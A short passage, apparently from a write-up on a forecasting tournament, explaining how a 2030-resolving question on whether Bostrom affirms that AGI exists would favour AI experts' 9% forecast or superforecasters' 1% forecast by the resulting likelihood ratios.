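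The next large batch of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1.
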